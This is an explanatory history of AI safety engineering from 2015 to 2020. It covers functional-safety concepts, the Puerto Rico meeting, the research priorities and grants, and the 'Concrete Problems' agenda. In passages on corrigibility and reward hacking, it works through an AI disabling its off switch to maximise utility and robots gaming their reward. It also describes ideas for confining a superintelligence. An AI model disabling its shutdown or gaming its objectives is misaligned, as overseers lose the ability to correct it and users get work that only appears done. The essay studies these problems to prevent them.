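# The meeting, book and workshops that established AI safety engineering, 2015 to 2020

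## Two meanings of safety before 2015

AI safety engineering is the attempt to make artificial intelligence systems safe through specification, analysis, testing and assurance. Assurance means producing justified confidence that a system has a required property. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, coined the phrase "AI safety engineering" in a 2011 talk, and for some years it referred more to a proposal than to an established field. Between 2015 and 2020, a closed meeting in Puerto Rico, an edited book and three series of workshops gave researchers places to meet and publish on the subject.

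Before 2015, researchers used the word "safety" in two ways. Engineers of railways, aircraft and chemical plants had long used it to mean preventing the harm that machines cause when they fail. A younger and smaller group, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, used it to mean preventing the harm that future machines might cause if they worked well but pursued the wrong goal.

### Safety in the engineering tradition

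A safety-critical system, such as a braking system or a flight controller, is one whose failure can kill or injure people or do serious damage. During the 1980s companies increasingly used computers in these systems, often with poor results at first. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Electrical, Electronic and Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Control Systems* (2011) lists careless planning, inadequate safety requirements and weak procedures for checking software. Part of the difficulty was that software does not wear out. When a relay fails because it has degraded, engineers call this a random hardware failure, and they can measure how often relays of that type fail. A fault in a program causes a failure whenever the same circumstances recur, which engineers call a systematic failure. Testing was still necessary, but it could not show on its own that software was safe, and nobody had a widely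 accepted way to estimate the probability that complex software would fail.

European engineers already had a forum for such problems. EWICS, the European Workshop on Industrial Computer Systems, began in Stuttgart in June 1974, according to UIA's *European Workshop on Industrial Computer Systems (EWICS)*. Its Technical Committee 7, on reliability, safety and security, founded the SAFECOMP conference in 1979. SAFECOMP's *About the Conference* gives the aim as technology transfer between universities, industry and research institutes. The program committee still had that mix in 2018. SAFECOMP's *Conference Program and Practical Information* (2018) lists members from Siemens, Volvo, Draeger Medical and the European Space Agency alongside professors.

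Most of the tradition rests on two concepts, hazard and risk. A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm under some conditions in its surroundings. Risk is the severity of a harm combined with its probability. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) based its general standard for safety-related electronics, IEC 61508, on both, and its basic guide (IEC, 2004) illustrates them with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. An operator who lifts the cover to clean a spinning blade may lose a hand. A hazard analysis determines that when the cover rises 5 mm, the motor must cut out and the brake must stop the blade within a second. A risk assessment then determines how reliably this must happen, based on how bad the injury could be and how often people lift the cover.

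The answer to that last question is a safety integrity level, or SIL, from 1 to 4. For a function in continuous use, level 4 allows fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures an hour, and each level below it allows ten times as many as the one above, up to 10⁻⁵ at level 1. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) sets out these limits. IEC (2022) stresses that the level is a property of a safety function. For example, stopping the blade has a level, and the switch, circuit, motor and brake all contribute to meeting it.

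A rate of 10⁻⁸ an hour means one dangerous failure in roughly 11,400 years of running. Nobody can watch a machine for that long, so engineers have to argue for the figure from other evidence. Some comes from verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, and some from validation, which checks that the specification is what people needed. Validation is easy to neglect, but faulty specifications were the primary cause of 44% of the 34 control-system incidents in a British study summarized by the IEC. The result is a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. An assessor can then challenge it point by point.

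### A camera that errs 360 times an hour

Suppose a car's camera feeds a classifier, a program trained to name what an image shows. It makes 10 decisions a second, or 36,000 an hour, and gets 1% of them wrong, which is 360 errors an hour. The strictest SIL allows 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures an hour. By that standard, the classifier seems to be 36 billion times too unreliable.

*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) similarly calculates that, at ten images a second, a classifier would need an accuracy of 0.99999997 to reach even the lowest aviation level, 10⁻³ failures an hour. This calculation assumes that every wrong answer is a dangerous failure, but very few are. The 360 are wrong answers from a component, while the 10⁻⁸ is a rate of dangerous failures of a function, in a particular vehicle on particular roads. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from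 Machine Learning* (2020) makes the same distinction between an error, which is a wrong answer, and a failure, which is the loss of the ability to do the job.

To get from one to the other, an engineer needs to know which errors matter. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, count a perception error as safety-relevant only if it changes the vehicle's safety decision, so that the car brakes hard unnecessarily or fails to brake when it should. For example, falsely detecting a car in the next lane may not affect braking.

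The engineer also needs to know how the errors fall in time, and here the answer can swing enormously. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through a system that warns pilots when they taxi toward a no-entry sign. The safety assessment allows it to miss a sign in at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations. The system examines 12 images on the approach and confirms a sign if at least 6 of them contain a detection, so it misses the sign only when 7 or more images fail. If each image fails independently with probability *p*, then

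P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, *i*) · *p*ⁱ · (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 7 to 12.

If the model is wrong on one image in ten (*p* = 0.1), the probability of a miss is about 5 × 10⁻⁵. This is below the target of one in five thousand, and Pai sets the requirement at *p* = 0.1.

The result depends on the errors being independent. Suppose a car uses the 1% classifier in the same arrangement and passes ten signs an hour, and every missed sign is dangerous. If the errors are independent, the car misses about 8 signs in a trillion, or 8 × 10⁻¹¹ an hour, which is more than a hundred times better than SIL 4 requires. If the errors instead come in runs, because the glare that hides a sign in one image also hides it in the next eleven, the same classifier with the same 1% error rate misses one sign in a hundred. That is one missed sign every ten hours, or ten million times the SIL 4 limit.

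Real images a tenth of a second apart look much alike, so misses in successive images are neither fully independent nor fully dependent, and someone has to measure how dependent they are. Oboril and colleagues admit that their own model scores one miss lasting 500 frames the same as 100 misses of 5 frames each.

The risk from a perception error also depends on exposure, since missing a car does no harm if it is pulling away. Oboril and colleagues therefore multiply the rate of perception errors by the probability of being in a situation where such an error causes a collision. They estimated that probability at about a fifth, using drone recordings of German motorways. They also tried a laser-based detector that found around 90% of objects. In 1.4 hours of recordings, only 17 of 25,200 frames contained a severe miss, but the model still predicted a serious collision every 0.4 hours, compared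 with one in about 130,000 hours for human drivers on those roads. They chose an academic detector as an illustration and assumed the worst case, a stationary car ahead.

Finally, something else may catch the error. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, concluded that a single learned perception channel could not reach SIL 3 on a driverless freight train. They proposed two independent channels and a voter that reports an obstacle as soon as either channel does. This again depends on independence, since two networks trained on similar pictures may well miss the same obstacle.

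Engineers have long had tools for assembling such pieces. In a HAZOP (hazard and operability) study, a team examines the ways a system could deviate from its intended behavior. A fault tree traces an accident back to the combinations of faults that could produce it. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) combines the two to derive a component's target from the target for a whole underwater vehicle. These calculations all date from 2020 or later, though the concepts are decades older. In 2014, an engineer could have identified what was missing between the 1% and the 10⁻⁸ but would have had little published help in supplying it.

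### Safety from a machine that works

The other meaning of safety concerns a capable system that works correctly but pursues an objective its makers should not have given it. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines until they far surpass human intelligence. For decades, interest in the idea came mostly from futurists and novelists.

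In 2008 Eric Horvitz commissioned a panel to look into it, along with nearer-term concerns such as privacy, criminal misuse and legal liability. Horvitz was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main American society. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, all established researchers, including Andrew Ng and Barbara Grosz. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA.

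*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reports overall skepticism about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control, and a suggestion that scientists tell the public how unlikely such outcomes were. The panelists also wanted more research on understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems, which anyone at SAFECOMP could have endorsed. In his later slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, co-chair Bart Selman summed up the panel's mood as "no high urgency" and described a change of sentiment among many AI researchers five years on, chiefly because machine perception had started to work.

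Yampolskiy took the opposite view of the urgency. His 2011 talk, published as *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering* (Yampolskiy, 2013), opens by attacking machine ethics, the effort to build machines that make moral judgments. He argues that ethical norms are not universal, so no code could satisfy all of humanity. He adds that a machine that matched human moral performance would sometimes act immorally, as people do, and that nobody should accept this from a designed product. He wanted a new field, AI safety engineering, to build machines that were "inherently safe and law abiding" instead.

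His proposals, which had little to do with failure rates, included keeping a superintelligent system sealed off and asking it only "safe questions", ones that people could answer unaided, given time. For example, if two cancer treatments look equally promising and each takes three years to test, the system could be asked which to try first. The answer fits in a single bit, so it has little room for a hidden message, and a wrong answer wastes only the three years. He also proposed a grand challenge to find safety mechanisms that survive thousands of generations of self-improvement, ideally with each generation producing a proof of its own safety that outsiders can check. He called it unethical to do research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and proposed review boards that could deny such research funding.

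Although the paper has "safety engineering" in its title, it cites nothing from functional safety. Its sources are machine ethics, philosophy, futurism and Yampolskiy's own work on recognizing avatars. The gap shows in the grand challenge, because a proof establishes that a system meets a specification, and the British incident study suggests that the fault is often in the specification.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, made that part his subject. His *Superintelligence* (2014) collected a decade of arguments about machines far smarter than people in practically every field. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, retell his best-known example, in which a system whose only goal is to make paperclips turns the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory. Limiting the order to one million paperclips does not help, because the system can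 never be quite certain of its count, so it keeps counting and converts the planet into counting equipment.

Two claims make the story persuasive. The orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a more intelligent system won't necessarily have kinder goals. Instrumental convergence holds that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps, such as gathering resources and preventing anyone from switching the system off. Both claims depend on treating the system as a single-minded maximizer, but Burden et al. point out that people reach human-level intelligence without being single-minded maximizers. Even so, Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised the book, and it brought the concern to a much wider public.

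An engineer would call the paperclip machine's wrong goal a systematic failure in its specification, so the two meanings of safety are closer than they look. But a braking system becomes safer as it gets better at braking, whereas a machine with the wrong goal does more damage the better it works. The evidence also differs, because a risk assessment needs a frequency, a severity and a stated environment, while Bostrom could offer only argument about a machine that nobody had built. Confinement also treats the machine itself as an adversary trying to escape, while IEC 61508 does not cover even human intruders.

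### What a meeting, a book and a workshop can each do

Yampolskiy closed his paper by asking readers to start specialized, peer-reviewed journals and conferences on AI safety. He expected these to attract scientists, who would then write practical algorithms and run experiments.

An invited meeting is the quickest thing to set up, and its influence depends on who is invited. Because the AAAI panelists were leading figures, their conclusions could be taken as the view of the field. IJCAI (2009), the program of a large international AI conference, lists an hour that July for them to present highlights, and Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traces that long-running project back to the panel. But the choice of whom to invite also shapes the conclusions. The panel's members came from within AI, although the warnings they considered had, by Selman's account,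 come from outside it. The Puerto Rico meeting of January 2015 used the same format.

An edited volume turns reports and talks into chapters that scholars can cite. The AAAI panel's report was first a document from its two chairs, and Springer later printed it in the collection *Singularity Hypotheses* as *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012). Yampolskiy's talk also appeared in an edited volume, two years after he gave it. Editors can bring together work by authors who would never attend the same conference. How strictly the chapters are reviewed depends on the editors.

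A co-located workshop is a small meeting held alongside a large conference, with its own call for papers and its own reviewers. It can draw its audience from people already attending the conference. Schoitsch, who reported on a workshop that had accompanied SAFECOMP since 2006, put attendance at the 2012 conference at about 150. In 2018, SAFECOMP accepted 20 of 63 submissions to its main program, each reviewed by at least three people. The five workshops, including a new one on AI safety called WAISE, were held on the Tuesday, separately from the main program, and their papers appeared in a separate volume of Springer's Lecture Notes in Computer Science. Newcomers could therefore publish through a safety engineering conference without review by its main committee, but the engineers could miss the workshops by arriving on Wednesday.

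## The Puerto Rico meeting of January 2015 and its research priorities

The Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit that began in 2014 and works on large-scale risks from technology, held its first conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from January 2 to 5, 2015. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists a scientific organizing committee of eleven. The committee included Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the AAAI panel of 2009, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Peter Norvig of Google, who together wrote the standard AI textbook. It also included the three founders of DeepMind, an AI company that Google had bought a year earlier. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and the institute's president, was also a member. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and a co-founder of the institute, paid for the meeting, according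 to the institute's *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016).

The organizers barred the press and applied what they called Chatham House rules, under which nobody could share a talk or a remark without the speaker's permission. This was stricter than the usual Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard as long as they do not reveal who said it.

Saturday morning opened with four review talks, on law, economics, the routes to human-level AI and the long-term future. Three-hour sessions followed, each with a few 20-minute talks and a panel. In the first, economists discussed how to gain from AI without damaging the labor market. On Sunday morning, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and others discussed whether human-level AI would come, when, and whether engineers would design it or copy it from the brain. Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Elon Musk spoke at the afternoon session, "Intelligence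 explosion: science or fiction?" Monday's sessions covered law and ethics, including who should pay when an autonomous system causes harm.

The program had no session devoted to testing or verifying AI systems. The closest topics were a question on Monday about how to ensure that autonomous systems do what people want and one on Sunday about containing a superintelligent machine.

### Who was in the room

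The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* contains short biographies of 77 participants. Counting each person once, by main affiliation, gives this division:

| Community | People | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Groups concerned with AI risk or existential risk | 20 | Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Max Tegmark |
| University research in AI and computer science | 19 | Stuart Russell, Thomas Dietterich, Richard Sutton |
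| Other companies, founders and investors | 12 | Elon Musk, Dileep George |
| Google and DeepMind | 11 | Demis Hassabis, Ilya Sutskever |
| Law, ethics and moral psychology | 6 | Ryan Calo, David Vladeck, Joshua Greene |
| Economics and business research | 5 | Erik Brynjolfsson, Robin Hanson |
| Other | 4 | a neuroscientist, a physicist |

Some people would fit in two rows. Google's general counsel, for instance, is a lawyer but is listed under Google. However these people are sorted, none of the 77 biographies describes a specialist in assuring safety-critical systems. Benja Fallenstein, a mathematician working on "Friendly AI", comes closest with an interest in formal verification. Richard Mallah had run risk management systems during the financial crisis, but for an investment firm.

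The biographies are only a few lines long and may omit relevant experience, and seven people in the group photograph have no biography at all. One of them is JB Straubel, then the technical chief of Tesla, which had to consider the safety of parts such as brakes. We also can't tell from the attendance list whether the organizers invited safety engineers who did not attend. Still, the AAAI panel had drawn its members from within AI, while this meeting also included economists, lawyers and philosophers, but not the people who certify flight controllers.

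### A letter that almost anyone could sign

Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, drafted a short open letter and a longer list of research priorities around the time of the meeting. In the host institute's review of the year, Conn (2015) recalls that few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the meeting and that essentially everyone present had signed the letter by its end.

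The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is mild. Its signatories write that AI is progressing steadily, that its benefits could be huge, and that AI research has mostly produced techniques that are neutral as to purpose. They recommend more research on making AI robust and beneficial, so that AI systems "do what we want them to do". They do not mention superintelligence or human extinction, and they give no dates.

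That made the letter easy to sign, so a signature reveals little about what a person thought of Bostrom's arguments. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, listed over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers as signatories on January 11. By the end of the year the letter had more than 8,000 signatures, and it now has 11,251. Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the three best-known researchers in deep learning, all signed, and so did Yampolskiy. The Future of Life Institute's next famous letter on AI risk was much less accommodating. Magzter's *To Fear AI, or Not, That Is the Question* contrasts the collegial mood of 2015 with the institute's call in March 2023 for an immediate pause in the most advanced research.

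### Four areas of robustness research

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) divides its priorities into short-term and long-term. Some of the short-term priorities follow the meeting's program. They cover forecasts of which jobs machines will take and questions of liability, privacy and autonomous weapons. Russell and his colleagues point out that if self-driving cars halved the 40,000 deaths a year on American roads, the makers might receive 20,000 lawsuits rather than thanks. The other short-term priorities are in four areas of computer science, which are verification, validity, security and control. The long-term priorities cover what each of these areas would require if machines came to outperform people at most cognitive tasks.

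**Verification** addresses the question "Did I build the system right?" Russell and colleagues want proofs that a system satisfies stated formal properties. They hold up as an example seL4, the core of an operating system, which its developers checked mathematically against a specification to rule out crashes and unsafe operations. A program like seL4 runs on a known machine, but a robot acts in a world that its designer only partly knows, so they suggest proving the weaker claim that the robot acts correctly given what it knows.

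Learning makes this harder. Statistical learning theory does offer guarantees, and a textbook version shows their price. Suppose a learner chooses among |H| possible rules and finds one that fits all *m* of its training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the rule's true error rate is no more than ε, provided that

*m* ≥ (1/ε) · (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)).

For a small classifier whose settings fill a million bits, |H| is 2 to the power of 1,000,000. The formula requires about seven billion labeled examples to guarantee at most one error in 10,000 with 99% confidence. Even then, the guarantee covers only new cases drawn independently from the same source as the training data, so it does not cover a car driving into its first snowstorm. Russell and colleagues call such sample sizes prohibitive and the assumptions somewhat unrealistic.

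For the long term, Russell and colleagues extend verification to systems that rewrite themselves. Suppose a machine may install a new version of itself only after proving that version safe. The new version will also act on proofs, so the old one has to show that whatever its successor proves is true. If both reason in the same formal system, that system has to prove its own consistency, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent system of sufficient strength can. This is a serious obstacle to Yampolskiy's grand challenge, and Russell and colleagues leave open whether anyone can get around it.

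**Validity** is the question "Did I build the right system?" A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behavior satisfies requirements ψ", and a verified system can still go wrong in two ways. The first is that φ is false. For example, a proof that a car stops within 40 meters on a dry road does not apply on ice. The second is that ψ is a bad requirement. Russell and colleagues illustrate this with a robot vacuum cleaner that has to clean up as much dirt as possible and can also empty its container. If the floor holds 50 grams of dirt, a robot that collects it once scores 50. A robot that collects the same dirt ten times, tipping it out in between, scores 500 but leaves the floor no cleaner. The requirement should have concerned the state of the floor. A proof could not have revealed this mistake, because there is no formal definition of "desirable"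 to check ψ against.

In the long-term half, this becomes value alignment, which means making an AI system's objectives and behavior match what people want. Nobody can write down everything people care about. Even encoding the law literally would be infeasible, and the result would be unsatisfactory because legislators assume that human readers will apply their words flexibly. A capable learner might also manipulate its own reward signal. One proposed approach is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a person's preferences from their behavior.

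**Security** concerns manipulation by unauthorized parties. Heartbleed, a bug discovered in 2014, let attackers read the memory of web servers. Russell and colleagues suggest that hardware which enforces rules about memory use could greatly reduce such flaws, and that safety-critical systems should get it first. In the long term, the threat might come from the AI system itself, so they propose "containers" for systems that might behave badly in less controlled surroundings, citing Yampolskiy's earlier work on confinement.

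**Control**, the last topic, covers the question "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" In the short term, this includes how an automated car hands over to its driver. The long-term concern is that a system may disable its off switch because being switched off would stop it from finishing its task, which is an example of instrumental convergence. Suppose a system gets a utility of 1 for finishing its task and 0 for being switched off, and there is a 10% chance that its operators will switch it off. Its expected utility is 0.9 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch, so a pure maximizer disables it. Its designers could make it indifferent by also giving it 1 for being switched off, but if they give it slightly more than 1, it gets the most utility by pressing the switch itself. Researchers call a system that does not resist correction "corrigible", and Russell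 and colleagues considered both theory and experiments on corrigibility feasible in 2015. They discuss the intelligence explosion at the very end, and begin by quoting the AAAI panel's skepticism about it.

### What happened to the engineers' words

Russell and colleagues took verification and validation from software engineering, along with the two questions that distinguish them, but changed both terms. In engineering, verification includes tests and inspections as well as proof, whereas they mean mainly proof. They also replaced validation, which is an activity, with "validity", a property that a system has or lacks. The scope of validity keeps growing. The specification for the blade under the hinged cover fits in one sentence, while the long-term specification would have to cover human values in general.

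The security priority came from the field of computer security, where the adversary is normally a person. The idea of "meaningful human control" came from the debate over autonomous weapons. Corrigibility, its long-term counterpart, came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's group in Berkeley.

Russell and colleagues leave out other parts of the engineering tradition. They write of safety-critical systems and cite two books on neural networks in high-assurance settings, but they don't discuss hazard analysis or safety cases, and they set no tolerable rate of failure. They want systems whose benefits are "guaranteed", whereas a safety engineer would accept a small enough risk. The document thus made one kind of safety problem respectable, the gap between what people want and what a correctly working machine does, and it favored proof as the remedy. The vacuum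 cleaner example suits this purpose because it shows a specification fault that anyone at SAFECOMP would have recognized and is also a small-scale version of Bostrom's paperclip machine.

### The grants

Musk announced a gift of $10 million after the meeting, and the institute asked for proposals. Tegmark (2015) reported in *AI grant results* that about 300 applications came in, for a total of about $100 million. Reviewers invited roughly the strongest quarter of applicants to submit full proposals, and on July 1 the institute named 37 winners.

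The Future of Life Institute has published three different totals for its 2015 grants: "about $7 million" in its announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, $7.1 million in its annual report, and $6.5 million on its current page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. The 37 amounts itemized in the annual report add up to $6,704,830, which is the best figure available. The higher totals may reflect the money on hand. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), Musk's contribution to this round was capped at $6 million, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, added $1,186,000, for a total of $7,186,000.

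Of the itemized sum, 32 research projects received $4,756,023. Bostrom received $1.5 million for a policy research center, and four conference and education programs shared the remaining $448,807. Russell's project on value alignment was the largest of the 32, at $342,727. Owain Evans received $227,212 to infer people's preferences from their choices even when they procrastinate or plan badly. Simpler forms of inverse reinforcement learning cannot do this because they assume that people choose optimally. Dietterich, then president of AAAI, received $200,000 to work on "unknown unknowns", features of the world that a system's designers did not anticipate. His system would detect anything unfamiliar, rule out unsafe actions and only then pursue its goal, asking people for help where necessary.

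Three projects with verification in their titles received a combined $337,563, about 5% of the total. One, led by André Platzer at Carnegie Mellon, concerned physical systems under AI control, the kind of machine that safety engineers certify. Under another grant, Seth Baum received $100,000 to draw fault trees, an engineering tool, for the ways in which people might build a dangerous superintelligence. Engineers can base a fault tree for a train on measured failure rates of relays and brakes, but Baum would have to use estimates, and he concedes in his proposal that there is "deep uncertainty" about the technology.

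Open Philanthropy was pleased with the winners but noted that deep learning was somewhat under-represented. It suspected this was partly because reviewers had told finalists that requests below $100,000 stood a better chance, and some strong groups withdrew. The gap was awkward because progress in deep learning was a large part of why people had come to San Juan.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017), the grantees produced over 40 academic publications, and the grants led to 15 workshops and 5 courses. In a later assessment, Open Philanthropy cited the institute's count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organized or attended. Open Philanthropy believed the program had made safety research look more legitimate to AI researchers in neighboring fields, but was unsure by how much.

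### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, who had sat on the AAAI panel and was now chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, thought such work premature. In a February 2015 interview, reprinted by Splinter as *The case against killer robots, from a guy actually working on artificial intelligence*, he said he saw no path from current software to machines that "turn evil". He argued that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, because translation programs had already been trained on far more parallel text than anyone could read in a lifetime and still translated worse than people. He said the danger might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and that he did not work on it for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He repeated the comparison a year later in Higginbotham (2016), *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, and was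 still using it in 2017. He considered job losses the serious problem.

The comparison combines two claims, that the danger is remote and that nobody can do useful work on it yet. Russell and colleagues address the first in the priorities document, though without naming Ng. They point out that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction, so experts' confidence that something is far off is poor evidence that it is. They also argue that the danger need not be likely to justify work on it, since people insure their homes against fires that will probably never happen.

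The insurance analogy is a weak answer to the second claim, because a homeowner can buy a policy that is known to pay out, while nobody knew whether research on corrigibility would be useful. The list of problems is a better answer. The vacuum cleaner is neither evil nor conscious, and a researcher could study its faulty objective in 2015 with a toy program. Ng had helped develop one of the tools, inverse reinforcement learning, for which the document cites a 2000 paper he wrote with Russell.

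Russell answered the Mars comparison in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He argued that nobody was trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments were spending heavily to make AI more capable. He thought a closer parallel was a plan to send humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe when they arrived. This reply is stronger than the insurance argument because it bases the timing of safety work on what engineers are already building rather than on a forecast.

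Some of Ng's opponents agreed that human-level AI was far off. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directed the Cambridge center and attended the meeting, thought it was at least decades away and possibly centuries, but he concluded in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Ó hÉigeartaigh 2015) that researchers would need all of that time. Ng had cited machine translation to show how far machines had to go, but it has since improved too much to illustrate that. Ng's objection also didn't apply to the short-term half of the document, which dealt with cars and software that companies were already building, or to the economic research, which dealt with his own chief worry.

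### An agenda from a closed meeting

The other objection is that an invited group set the agenda in private. McMillan (2015), in *AI Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World's Brightest Minds*, described a "closed-door conference" at a resort. The group produced a list of priorities, and a donor who was present then paid for research on them. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who also attended, wrote a few weeks later that the public needed a place in these discussions too.

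The organizers said they kept the meeting private to make discussion candid and constructive. This is plausible, because a Google executive who speculated openly about superintelligence could expect press coverage the next day. The secrecy was also limited, since the program page links to slides for 13 of the 17 scheduled talks, and the letter, the priorities and the call for proposals were all public.

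The grants are a rough measure of how far the benefits spread. People who had not attended led 23 of the 37 winning projects. The 14 leaders who had attended received $3,574,167, or 53% of the money, but their share falls to 40% without Bostrom's center. Attendees may simply have been the people most interested in the subject, and nobody has published how many of them applied and failed. Open Philanthropy judged that the review panel had favored neither mainstream academics nor established safety groups. It also disclosed that its staff had friends, former colleagues and housemates among the applicants and their organizations.

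The choice of guests probably mattered more than the fact that the meeting was private. The institute published the research priorities with its call for proposals, so an expert on safety cases could have applied in early 2015, but the priorities did not include safety cases.

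## From priorities to named technical problems, 2016 to 2017

The 2015 priorities gave researchers subjects to work on but few experiments to run. "Validity" covered everything from a robot vacuum cleaner to human values in general, and a workshop that called for papers on it would have had trouble comparing the results. In 2016 two papers divided the subject into smaller pieces. Kush Varshney of IBM started from a definition of safety used in engineering. Six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley listed five problems based on the ways machine learning goes wrong.

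### Five problems and a cleaning robot

*Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016) announced the list on June 22 and described most earlier discussion of AI risk as "very hypothetical and speculative". In an August interview, published as *Transcript* (Conn, 2016), Olah's co-author Dario Amodei said he had found mostly unconnected papers on particular failures across machine learning. He had also read Bostrom and Yudkowsky on machines smarter than people. He wanted something in between, about systems that people were building or would build within a few years.

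Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, define an accident as a case where a designer had a task in mind, perhaps only informally, but the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. The definition excludes attackers and deliberate misuse. They illustrate it with a fictional office-cleaning robot and sort accidents by where the design went wrong.

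The designer may have written the wrong objective. One possible result is a negative side effect, which is harm to something the objective does not mention. For example, a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room has no reason to avoid breaking a vase in its path. Another is reward hacking, in which the robot meets the objective as written but defeats its purpose. If it earns reward for seeing no messes, it can close its eyes. If its reward depends on how much bleach it uses, which normally tracks how much it cleans, it can pour the bleach down the drain.

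Sometimes the designer can recognize good work but can't check it often. The robot should throw out candy wrappers and keep stray cellphones. It could always get this right by asking everyone in the office about every object, but the constant questions would make it impractical. Amodei and colleagues call this problem scalable oversight. They suggest showing a learning program its reward on a random 10% of attempts and testing whether it learns nearly as fast as one that sees every reward.

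Even with the right objective, a system can do harm while it learns or when conditions change. Safe exploration is the problem of trying new things without causing a disaster. A robot should be able to experiment with ways to mop without putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Programmers can give a robot helicopter a fixed routine to climb when it gets too near the ground, but this works only if they can list the dangers in advance.

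The fifth problem, distributional shift, is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. Amodei and colleagues want a system to perform well on the new data and also to detect when it is performing badly. One standard remedy gives each training example a weight equal to its frequency in use divided by its frequency in training. If snow appears in 1% of a car's training images but 20% of the images it receives on the road, each snowy training image gets a weight of 20. If only 100 of 10,000 training images are snowy, a fifth of the performance estimate depends on those 100. If none are, the method cannot correct for snow. The method also assumes that the right answer for a given image stays the same, which nobody can test without labeled data from the new conditions, so the system can fail without anyone noticing.

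Most of this had appeared in the 2015 priorities, where the vacuum cleaner was a case of reward hacking and "validity" also covered side effects. Amodei and colleagues added a set of simple experiments for each problem, many of which a graduate student could start immediately. They also gave formal proof a much smaller role. They praised the formal verification of an aircraft collision avoidance system, but considered such verification often infeasible for modern machine learning. MIRI presented its own list of six problems in 2016, in *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, but started from highly capable future systems.

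### The price of a vase

The side-effects problem shows how quickly an informal worry can become a calculation. Listing every object that the robot must not break is hopeless, so Amodei and colleagues suggest a general penalty for changing the environment. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the robot's total reward as

total = *r* − β · *d*,

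where *r* is the reward for the task, *d* measures how far the environment has moved from some baseline, and β is the weight of the penalty.

Suppose the robot earns 10 points for delivering the box and loses 1 point for every ten seconds it takes. The direct route takes 20 seconds and breaks the vase, while the detour takes 30 seconds. The box's new position counts as 1 unit of change and a broken vase counts as 4.

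| Plan | Task reward *r* | Change *d* | Total at β = 0.1 | Total at β = 1 | Total at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go through the vase | 8 | 5 | **7.5** | 3 | −42 |
| Go around it | 7 | 1 | 6.9 | **6** | −3 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

Without a penalty, the robot breaks the vase to save ten seconds. With a penalty weight of 0.1 it still does, and with a weight of 1 it goes around the vase. At 10 it does nothing, because delivering the box is itself a change. The robot takes the detour only when the weight β is between 0.25 and 7.

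The range of workable weights narrows when the robot has a second job. Krakovna and colleagues point out that making an omelette requires breaking eggs. If an omelette is worth 7 points and the broken eggs count as 4 units of change, the robot cooks only when β is below 1.75. A designer who tested the robot only on the vase and chose a weight of 5 would have a robot that carried things carefully but would not cook.

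Researchers found the same trade-off in larger simulations. In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a set of game-like tasks, the penalty almost always reduced performance, and no single weight was clearly best. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), a program did nothing when the penalty was too large, so the experimenters raised the weight gradually from 0.001 to 0.1 while the program learned.

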